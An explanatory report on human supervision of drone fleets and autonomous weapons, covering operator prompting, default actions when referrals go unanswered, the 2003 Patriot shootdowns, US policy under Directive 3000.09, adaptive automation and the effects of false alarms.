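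In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested how often a planner should interrupt the operator with a new schedule. Participants supervised three drones, one of them armed, and a surface vessel. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a button turned green and a sound played to signal a plan that the software estimated was better. Participants could accept it, change it or keep the old one. The software could produce such a plan about every ten seconds, but held it back until the next prompt.

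The interval between prompts had no significant overall effect. In direct comparisons, operators searched less area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, while 45 and 120 seconds gave similar results. The planner may be part of the cause. Vehicles searched when they had nothing else to do, and longer intervals delayed their other tasks, which left more time for searching. In trials where an operator accepted every plan, the searched area also grew as prompts became less frequent. Overload doesn't explain the difference well, because operators were busy only 44% of the time on average and utilization didn't differ significantly between intervals.

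These results come from only nine of the 31 participants, the ones who reliably looked at new plans when prompted. The rest ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. The nine also performed best, played more video games than average and had no military experience. They changed about a third of the plans and found up to 50% more targets than the operator who accepted every plan. That supports letting people adjust a plan, but it doesn't show how often to prompt an ordinary military operator, who might ignore the prompts.

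### Who sets the priorities, and what if they are wrong?

Every ranking depends on someone's judgement of what matters. In the mine search, the researchers decided that one false alarm was as bad as 15 waiting videos. Mitchell and colleagues gave participants six ranked goals, from returning every drone to base on time (the highest) to answering messages (the lowest). In the experiment on prompts, the operator gave each target a high, medium or low priority, which a simulated command centre could change.

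A commander can decide before a mission that possible weapons outrank blocked roads, but the software has to estimate the value and review time of each case before anyone has looked at it. A classifier score of 0.6 for a truck doesn't indicate whether the review will take ten seconds or three and a half minutes, and in the three-case example an 11-second error was enough to lose everything.

A display that shows one case at a time makes the software's ranking mistakes hard to notice. In the rescue experiments, participants with this display couldn't see the next alarm until they had fixed the current robot or switched it off as beyond repair. An operator with a full list might notice that the software has ranked an armed truck twelfth, but reading the list takes attention away from the current case.

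In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested taking the shortest case first with unreliable software and reported that performance stayed stable. But the errors were failures that the software didn't detect, so those robots never joined the queue, and the experiment didn't test cases that join it in the wrong place.

If the queue is rarely empty, a case ranked too low may expire before anyone sees it, and the software then gets no feedback that the rank was wrong. The operator could expose some of these mistakes by picking a case at random from the queue, instead of by rank, for one review in 20. With 50 platforms, that would be about three reviews an hour. Unlike checks on discarded images, these reviews would add no work, because the cases are already waiting for the operator.

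## What should the system do when no one answers in time?

Designers decide before the mission what the system does when a referral reaches its deadline unanswered. For example, a drone that has referred a possible armed truck to its operator can hold fire and fly on, keep watching the truck, withdraw, pass the case to another person, or act as if the operator had approved.

Holding fire and keeping watch both spare the truck, but keeping watch ties up the drone. If ten of 50 drones are circling while they wait for an answer, only 40 are still searching. Withdrawing saves a drone that is low on fuel or under fire, but the drone usually loses the target. Stopping can be unsafe for unarmed machines too, so a delivery robot that gets no answer halfway across a road should go back to the pavement.

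Passing the case to a second operator works only if that person has enough time. If the decision is due in 60 seconds and the system waits 50 before it tries someone else, the second operator gets ten. Designers can also chain these actions, so that the drone watches for five minutes, alerts a second operator and then flies home. The chain has to end in something the drone can do alone, because the second operator may not answer either.

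### When holding costs less than acting

Let p be the probability that the target is valid, W the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a valid target. Acting does harm only if the target is not valid, and holding only if it is:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × W

expected cost of holding = p × M

Holding is cheaper when p × M is less than (1 − p) × W. Rearranged, the rule is to hold when

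p < W / (W + M)

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 0.9. Counting a missed target as a loss of 1, the expected loss for the truck that scored 0.6 is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 if the system strikes and 0.6 if it holds.

In the running example, the drone refers only trucks that score between 0.2 and 0.9. If the scores are accurate probabilities, every referred truck is below the bar for a strike, so holding fire is the right default. The scores may well be inaccurate, which is a further reason for caution when a wrongful strike is so much worse than a missed one.

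The rule so far treats an expired deadline as the end of the matter, but a drone that keeps watching may still get an answer. Let q be the chance that a correct answer arrives while the target is still in reach. Watching then misses a valid target only if the answer doesn't come, so its expected cost is p × (1 − q) × M, plus whatever the drone's time is worth. Leaving that out, acting immediately is better than watching only when

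p > W / (W + (1 − q) × M)

With W still nine times M and q at 0.8, the bar rises from 0.9 to about 0.98.

The answer is the opposite for missile defence. Suppose a radar shows something flying fast towards a base, and W is now the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If letting a missile through is four times as bad, the bar is 1/5, or 0.2. Every case in the same uncertain band, from 0.2 to 0.9, is at or above that bar, so the better default is to fire. Waiting also helps much less, because the missile may arrive before the answer does. If a correct answer had an 80% chance of coming in time, the bar would be about 0.56, and it would fall back to 0.2 as that chance dropped to zero.

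A strike on a truck can often wait for another day, but a hit on an occupied base is irreversible. The two harms are hard to measure on one scale, and a commander isn't free to choose any ratio between them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, however high the value of M.

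### How a default becomes the policy

In the simple queue model, more than a third of cases took longer than a minute with 50 platforms. Suppose the system applies its default to any case the operator hasn't opened within 60 seconds, and then removes it from the queue. Fewer cases expire than in the earlier calculation, because the clock stops when the operator opens a case and expired cases no longer delay the others. With the same random arrivals and 30-second reviews, the results are:

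| Platforms | Referrals per hour | Default decides | Operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 6 (10%) | 45% of the time |
| 90 | 108 | 24 (22%) | 70% of the time |
| 120 | 144 | 45 (31%) | 83% of the time |

The operator of 120 platforms has about ten free minutes in the hour and the queue never gets very long, but the system still applies the default in almost a third of cases because they expire before the operator answers. Most of these cases expire in busy spells, so the share handled by default is highest during an attack, when the decisions probably matter most.

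Suppose half of the 24 cases that expire each hour with 90 platforms are valid targets. If the system holds by default, about 12 valid targets escape each hour. If it acts by default, the drones carry out about 12 wrongful strikes each hour. If the harm of a wrongful strike (W) is nine times that of a missed target (M), the hourly harm is about 12M for holding and 108M for acting.

A veto window makes the second result look like human control. Management by exception counts silence as consent, so an official could truthfully report that an operator had the power to stop every strike of that kind. With 90 platforms, shortening the window from 60 seconds to 30 raises expired cases from 24 an hour to about 33. An engineer could make that change in a settings file without altering any written rule about human judgment.

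### Experiments on consent and exception

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared the two arrangements directly. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The software's suggestions were always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other. The researchers didn't tell participants which group they were in. They measured mission efficiency and how often participants caught wrong suggestions, and asked participants about workload, situation awareness and trust.

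Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. The ratings of workload, awareness and trust were less clear, because the effect of the automation level on them depended on the number of drones and the accuracy of the suggestions.

One plausible reason is that exception saves little work for an operator who wants to catch errors. To find the one wrong suggestion in 20, the operator has to check all 20 under either arrangement, and under exception has to check each one before its window closes. But 12 people split between two levels of accuracy are too few to measure how large the advantage is, and four drones may not have produced many expired cases.

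The four-drone experiment with the 30-second veto instead favors exception, since the veto group lost the least capacity to waiting. But exception is bound to look good on delay, because the software never waits for a late operator. Consent doesn't guarantee a proper check either, since pilots approved conflicting proposals.

Which arrangement is better depends on how often suggestions are wrong and how much worse a wrong action is than a missed right one. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and 24 cases expire each hour, exception lets through about one wrong action an hour, while consent blocks about 23 right ones. Exception is then better unless a wrong action is more than 19 times as bad as a missed right one. It would be reasonable for choosing search routes but very bad for strikes on people. To test this properly, an experiment would have to overload operators until many cases expired,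 then count wrong actions and missed right ones separately.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software classifies what the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist working on Patriot and other air-defence systems.

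During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence.

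The board blamed several things. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably also failed. The board found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

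The Patriot crew did answer in time, so a rule requiring human consent would not have saved the Tornado. A short wait probably would have saved it. In the terms used above, the crew treated q as zero, although the radar was about to supply better information.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew saw what looked like an incoming missile while their launchers were on standby and could not fire. A superior officer told them to bring the launchers to ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic engagement mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had meant to prepare for a decision, but readying the launchers changed the default from holding fire to firing.

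In 2005 the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot's performance pointed to poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak communications between units and largely automatic operation. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force concluded that operators should be more involved and have more control.

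With so many friendly flights, even a rare error makes an alarm much less likely to be real. Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It then raises about four false alarms, and an alarm has a 69% chance of being real. If it mistakes one sortie in 1,000, there are 41 false alarms and the chance falls to 18%. That is below the 20% threshold that applies even if letting a missile through is four times as bad as losing an aircraft. A default designed for a barrage of missiles can therefore be wrong when most aircraft are friendly, even with the same radar and software.

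An Army general asked Hawley's team how crews could stay vigilant through hours of boredom that might end in a minute of panic. Hawley says the failures arose because the Army had automated whatever it could without thinking enough about what was left for the crew to do, and had trained crews to trust the automation too readily. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then overruling it in seconds. His remedy includes much deeper training, because a crew that knows only the drill can't tell when the software is wrong.

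Other air-defence crews have made similar mistakes. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers the Patriot cases and three airliners that air defences shot down: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020.

### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how long that judgment should take or limit how many weapons one person may supervise. It also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only reports trucks.

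The closest thing to a default action is a rule that a weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If no one answers that request, the weapon must stop. But the rule doesn't require the weapon to refer each target to an operator while it stays within its limits, so a commander who allows two hours over a wide area leaves far more decisions to the software than one who allows five minutes over one road junction.

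Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), if an uncrewed platform with semi-autonomous weapons lost its communications link, the weapons were not to select and attack targets that a person had not already chosen. The policy section of the 2023 version has no separate rule for a lost link, so a designer has to work from the general rule on time and place. The 2012 text also listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failures that lead to unintended engagements, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

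The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive weapons, including ones that protect occupied bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, not people. The exemption fits the cost rule, since a missed attack could do great harm and a late answer is nearly useless. Another exemption, for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, is harder to justify on the same grounds because a missed attack may destroy only a machine.

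Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision because it still allowed waivers of the senior review and left key terms ambiguous. A defence official has since told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how the department can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

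The directive is due for another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. In late September, Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report, still cited the January 2023 version. A newer one could exist without being public. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it. The doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which people start actions to ones in which AI starts them while people monitor, which sounds much like a move from consent to exception.

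Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The draft would also require records of how systems select targets, and would create a store of data on failures and near misses. Manual control is useful only if somebody takes it, so this kind of fail-safe doesn't resolve what happens when a request goes unanswered. But the records could show how often the system acted on its default because no one answered. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) was still tracking the bill in mid-November. Senator Jack Reed, who introduced much of the committee's language, is in line to chair the committee from January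 2027.

The Pentagon does have an explicit rule for one kind of unanswered request, though it concerns paperwork. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment. If an official doesn't respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office. An unanswered request therefore goes to someone more senior and never counts as approved. The order doesn't change the rules for using the equipment.

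### Should silence mean holding fire?

The argument for holding fire is that a strike is final, while someone may find a wrongly spared truck again. Holding also makes overload visible, because commanders notice when valid targets escape for lack of an answer, and then have a reason to add operators or fly fewer drones. If the system strikes when no one answers, targets still get hit and the shortage of operators stays hidden, at least until someone discovers that a strike went wrong.

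Military planners object that holding fire forfeits engagements, and that the enemy can keep operators from answering. Jamming the link or sending out enough decoys would then protect every real target. The missed truck may also go on to kill people, so M can be much larger than the value of one destroyed vehicle. According to NDTV, the new targeting doctrine says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

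This objection is strong for defence against missiles and much weaker for offensive strikes. If the system fires when no one answers, an enemy who knows this can also exploit it by overloading the operators while civilians or friendly vehicles that resemble targets are in view. The threat of decoys is therefore a reason not to rely on either default for large numbers of cases. With 90 platforms, 12 valid targets an hour escape. Flying 50 instead cuts the share of cases that expire by more than half without allowing any unexamined strike, although the smaller fleet also finds fewer targets.

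In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that reliance on autonomous weapons should depend on their surroundings. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, and 20 hours into a firefight he authorised his men to engage what radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them, but he argues that software can't replace human judgment in close combat on the ground.

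His own case shows that a person who answers in time can be as wrong as the sensors, so it is a better reason to doubt signals that agree than to trust people. The Patriot cases also count against assuming that aircraft are easy to identify. Identification is easy when only enemies are flying, but the batteries in Iraq shared their airspace with tens of thousands of friendly flights.

A commander can make some of these judgments in advance, for example by allowing automatic fire at missiles approaching a ship for the next ten minutes and requiring consent for everything else. The commander can then weigh the consequences without time pressure, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. This arrangement still depends on every operator knowing which default is in force. In Scharre's account of the F/A-18, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not realise that the order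 would make the system fire.

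## Can automation take over when the operator is overloaded?

A default action settles a case only after its deadline has passed. With adaptive automation, the software takes over some tasks earlier, when the operator's workload gets too high, and returns them when the workload falls. Supporters argue that always-on automation makes operators inattentive, while too little automation leaves them overloaded during busy periods.

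Adaptive automation works as a control loop, like a thermostat. The software measures the operator's load and takes over some tasks when the load exceeds a trigger level. It keeps measuring and later gives the tasks back. A designer has to choose what to measure, which tasks to move and when to return them.

### Why one switching point isn't enough

With 90 platforms, the operator in the running example receives 108 referrals an hour and spends an average of 30 seconds on each. Suppose half the referrals are low-risk, such as blocked roads, and the software could decide them without the operator. Once five cases are waiting, the software starts deciding new low-risk cases. The operator keeps the cases already in the queue and still receives every new high-risk one.

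With a single switching point, the software stops helping as soon as the number of waiting cases drops from five to four. But a new case then has a 47% chance of arriving before the operator finishes the current one, which would bring the number back to five within seconds. Low-risk cases would keep disappearing from the operator's screen and coming back. If the software returns control only when two cases are waiting, the queue has to grow by three before the software takes over again. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats also use it to avoid switching on and off too often.

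The simple queue model gives these averages:

| Arrangement | Takeovers per hour | Cases the software decides per hour | Mean total delay for the operator's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 | 300 s |
| Takes over at five, returns at four | 11.3 | 9 | 109 s |
| Takes over at five, returns at two | 4.5 | 11 | 99 s |
| Constant help | – | 54 | 55 s |

The wider gap cuts the number of takeovers by more than half, and the software decides only about two more cases an hour. Constant help gives the shortest delay, but the software decides five times as many cases it had classed as doubtful. Adaptive automation achieves most of the reduction in delay with far fewer of those decisions.

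### What should trigger a takeover?

Queue length is available instantly and takes no effort to measure, but it doesn't reflect how difficult the cases are. Five waiting cases could take 50 seconds if they are all obvious, or more than 17 minutes if each takes three and a half minutes. Queue length also misses problems that nobody has noticed, which caused the longest delays in the four-drone experiment. And once the software takes over, the queue shrinks even if cases are still arriving just as fast, so the software may return control too early. Counting all new cases, including those the software decides, would help avoid this.

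Mission events can trigger automation before the workload rises. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when a particular kind of attack begins. But someone has to anticipate the event, and the automation starts whether or not the operator is struggling.

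Measuring the operator's performance avoids that second problem but takes time. In one experiment, the software waited until four changes had appeared on a map, about two and a half minutes into a five-minute mission, and then helped anyone who had noticed fewer than half. Four changes are a small sample, so the software can misjudge who needs help. If noticing two of the four is enough to pass, an operator who notices 30% of changes on average has a 35% chance of getting no help, and one who notices 60% has an 18% chance of getting help anyway.

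Operators can also unintentionally cause a performance trigger to give too little help. Miller's *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (2013) describes a participant in an earlier experiment who rushed through easy checks on the drones' health. The software counted the fast times as good performance, so it gave little help while the participant's other tasks suffered. Miller tested a trigger that gave more weight to important tasks. Overall performance was not significantly different, but participants were significantly less surprised by what the automation did.

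Physiological signals, such as heart rate, brain activity and pupil size, can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator, but they measure workload only indirectly. Heart-rate variability has to be averaged over many beats, and fear or physical effort can change the heartbeat as much as a long queue does. Normal readings also differ between people, so the software may need calibrating for each operator.

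Automated help can also distort the performance measure used to decide when to withdraw it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), written for the US Air Force, summarises experiments in which software changed the level of automation for image analysis according to how well participants did on five kinds of task. Performance improved when automation was high, but this made it harder to meet the conditions for lowering the level, so participants tended to stay at a high one. The researchers then made it easier to lower the level than to raise it. Participants spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

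### Did adaptive help beat constant help?

Parasuraman and colleagues' main experiment compared no help, constant help and adaptive help. Sixteen people each completed 12 five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified 20 targets from a drone, dealt with seven stops by a ground robot, answered radio calls and watched for icons that moved on a map. The help was software that identified the drone's targets. In the constant condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it also came on halfway through, but only for people who had done badly on the first four map changes.

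| Second half of the mission | No help | Constant help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their workload at 42.5 without help, 32.5 with constant help and 23.8 with adaptive help. All the differences between adaptive and constant help were statistically significant except the difference in answers to questions about the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues report the improvement in noticing changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another, but calculating it from their underlying percentages gives about 35%.

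But better timing can hardly explain the advantage of adaptive help. Under high load, every participant did badly enough to trigger it. Under low load, it failed to come on for three people the first time and for one person the second. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants therefore got the same help at the same moment as in the constant condition, and in the other four they got none. Leaving out the people who went without help didn't change the results. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps chance or participants' beliefs about the help. The experiment is good evidence that identifying targets automatically frees attention for other tasks, but it gives little support for adapting the help to the operator.

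Ruff and Calhoun's comparisons are better in this respect, because the level of automation did change with performance. But changing the level for any reason might keep people alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, therefore compared changes based on performance with changes at set times. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with only 24 participants in total, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group whose level changed with performance also had significantly more changes, and Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up in which each person in one group gets the same sequence of changes as a partner in the other.

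In a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell, a neural network used physiological signals to detect high workload in people operating simulated drones, and the software then helped them. The operators performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. Porat and colleagues note that the potential benefit was greater when the researchers tailored the automation and task difficulty to each operator instead of using group averages.

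Constant help can also increase workload in ways that do not show up in these comparisons. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers* (2018) tested a tool that helped ship operators notice changes. The tool seemed most useful to operators with low situation awareness, but it unexpectedly increased workload for operators who had not been interrupted. Overall, adaptive help has often beaten a fixed level of help, but whether it beats help given at set or random times depends on the experiment.

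### Does earlier workload carry over?

All these triggers respond to current conditions, but the same number of drones may feel harder to supervise after a busier period. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

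In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of four to 20 drones, and the swarm size stayed the same or changed by two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of eight to 24, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared ratings for the same swarm size after an increase, a decrease and no change.

Compared with no change in the number of drones, participants generally rated their workload the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease. Ten drones therefore tended to feel easier after eight than after 12. Accuracy hardly depended on whether a small change was an increase or a decrease. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

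Hunt and colleagues interpret the small-change results as workload left over from the previous clip, and suggest that a large change resets the operator's mental state. They had predicted that larger changes would shift workload ratings further from the baseline. The ratings showed the opposite, but the researchers still count the prediction as supported because of the supposed reset. The paper reports no significance tests for these patterns. A simpler explanation is that people may base each rating partly on the one they just gave, which would keep ratings high after a small decrease and low after a small increase even if no mental effort carried over.

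If the carry-over is real, the software should return tasks at a threshold well below the one at which it takes them, or wait a little before returning them. Hunt and colleagues suggest enlarging a swarm in small steps and shrinking it in large ones. For adaptive automation, that would mean taking over several kinds of task at once and returning them one at a time. In the example with switching points at five and two, returning all the low-risk cases together doubles the operator's referrals from 54 to 108 an hour. But seven-second clips can't show how long the effect of an hour's overload lasts, and judging referred cases is a very different job from watching for a missing drone.

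### Taking over at the worst moment

The conditions that overload the operator may also make the software less reliable. For example, a sandstorm can degrade the images from dozens of platforms, causing them to refer cases to the operator at once. The software then has to decide some of those cases from the same poor images.

A test of average accuracy could fail to reveal this. Suppose the software gets 5% of low-risk cases wrong in clear weather and 30% wrong in sandstorms, and one case in ten occurs in a sandstorm. Its average error rate is 7.5%. But if it takes over mainly in sandstorms, so that nine in ten of the cases it decides occur in one, it gets 27.5% of the cases it decides wrong. Some of those cases may not be low-risk, because the software also uses the images to decide which cases are.

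In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend only a moderate level of automation for decisions unless the software is fully reliable. For the drones, the software could sort the waiting images or suggest answers and leave the decisions to the operator. This is safer than letting the software decide but saves less time, particularly if the operator checks every suggestion. A designer could also prevent the software from taking over when image quality is poor, but the operator would then get no help in the worst conditions.

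### Getting the tasks back

When the software returns tasks, the operator has to find out what it decided and what has changed since. Porat and colleagues write that operators who switch between tasks or video feeds lose orientation and situation awareness, have a higher workload, and respond more slowly and less accurately. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure the effect of adaptive automation returning tasks, because the automation stayed on until the end of the mission.

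If the operator needs an extra minute each time control comes back, switching points at five and two take up 4.5 minutes an hour. A single switching point takes up more than 11 minutes, slightly more than all the operator's free time in the queue model. The backlog would then grow and trigger more help, so a badly designed trigger could cause some of the overload it was meant to relieve.

Operators may also be unsure which tasks are theirs. In the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They did better when the two steps had similar levels of automation than when the levels differed widely, and some acted on a mistaken belief about which level was active. With more automation, they also became complacent and missed a routing error after a series of correct routes.

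A flashing notice may not solve the problem. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed 35% of map changes that occurred while they were working on the drone's targets, but only 13% of those that occurred while the robot's status bar was flashing to show that it needed help. A notice that control has returned could also make operators miss other changes. A short list of the software's decisions, kept on screen until the operator dismisses it, would at least let the operator catch up between cases.

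### Letting the operator choose, or flying fewer platforms

The operator could instead decide when to hand tasks to the automation, an approach called adaptable automation. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares it to a supervisor giving work to a subordinate. The operator then knows which tasks are automated, but has to notice the overload and spend time changing the setting when time is already short.

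Ruff and Calhoun report an experiment in which people noticed changes slightly better when they chose the level of automation than when software chose it, but took slightly longer to analyse images. Their choices also varied strongly with personality. Highly extraverted participants chose management by exception, while less extraverted ones chose management by consent. That may be harmless for sorting images, but whether a weapon needs consent shouldn't depend on the operator's personality. A commander could set limits in advance and let the operator choose within them.

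Supervising fewer platforms avoids triggers and handbacks altogether. In the queue model, 70 platforms without help have a mean total delay of 100 seconds, almost the same as 90 platforms with software help that starts when five cases are waiting and stops when two are. Supervising the extra 20 platforms therefore means accepting 11 software decisions and four or five handbacks an hour. That may be worthwhile for delivery robots, but not where a wrong decision could kill someone.

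Even with 70 platforms, a sandstorm could still leave the last case waiting more than half an hour. A commander could plan the fleet so that the operator can handle ordinary traffic alone, and reserve adaptive automation for such bursts. In a sandstorm, the best tasks to hand over are those that don't depend on the images, such as tracking battery levels and sending drones home to recharge. Automating these frees the operator's time without relying on the software to interpret unclear images.

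## What do repeated false referrals do to operators and thresholds?

Letting software track the batteries gives the operator more time for referrals, but most of that time may still go to false ones. With 50 platforms, the operator in the running example receives 60 referrals an hour. If one in 100 is real, a real case appears about every 100 minutes, and the operator spends nearly 50 of those minutes reviewing false ones. In a two-hour shift, the operator has a 30% chance of seeing no real cases.

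Even good software can make mostly false referrals when weapons are rare, as enemy missiles were among the friendly flights over Iraq. Suppose an average of 0.6 of the fleet's 1,200 detections an hour are weapons, and the software refers every weapon but only 5% of the harmless objects. About 99% of its referrals are then false.

An operator who answered "nothing there" to every referral without opening an image would miss every weapon, but would still be right 99% of the time and keep the queue almost empty. A supervisor who checked only delays and overall accuracy would see no problem with the operator's work.

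### How people respond to unreliable alarms

When people respond less to alarms after many false ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, a term associated with a 1984 book by Breznitz. People may answer more slowly, answer only some alarms or ignore them all. They may also check the evidence more often, at least at first.

Schuler's 2024 University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from 22 studies in which people did another task while an imperfect aid raised alarms. For every ten-point drop in the percentage of alarms that were true, the share of alarms people followed without checking fell by about seven points, and the share they checked rose by about five. Checking became more common than blind following when fewer than about 70% of alarms were true. The results on checking come from only three articles, so the 70% figure is very approximate.

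When people can't check whether an alarm is true, some match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If 75% of alarms are true, they respond to about 75% of them. Someone who picks those alarms at random is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), whereas someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues that Schuler describes, just under 10% of participants instead ignored all alarms that were right 25% of the time and followed all alarms that were right 75% of the time.

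Manzey and colleagues (2014) found much more of this behaviour in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Most participants who couldn't check the evidence either followed or ignored at least 90% of alarms. They ignored that many only when half or fewer were true. When participants could check the evidence, these extremes largely disappeared, except with the worst aids. However, Schuler points out that a participant who followed every alarm early on and later ignored them all could count as having a mixed strategy. The cry-wolf effect predicts this pattern, so the experiment may understate the effect.

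The lowest share of true alarms in Manzey's experiments was 10%, compared with 1% in the running example. A drone operator can usually open the image, which should encourage checking, but none of these experiments shows how long people keep checking when 99 in 100 referrals are false.

### False alarms compared with misses

A designer who wants fewer false referrals usually has to accept more missed cases. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared how these two kinds of error affect the person using the aid. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for readings outside a safe range. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

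One group of eight students had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid flagged all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Mean time to report a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) |
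|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| False alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm aid took more than twice as long as those with no aid and were worse at recognising failures. They also accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms (35%).

The false-alarm aid also disrupted the joystick task before any alarm sounded. The aid was always right when it stayed silent, so students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may come to distrust everything the aid does because false alarms are so noticeable. Misses also hurt tracking, with an average error of 182, and the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

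Earlier experiments by the same research group found similar signs in people flying a simulated drone. When the aid raised more false alarms, pilots spent more time looking at the gauges and less on their other tasks. But most of those experiments included only two or three errors of the more common kind, too few to support firm conclusions.

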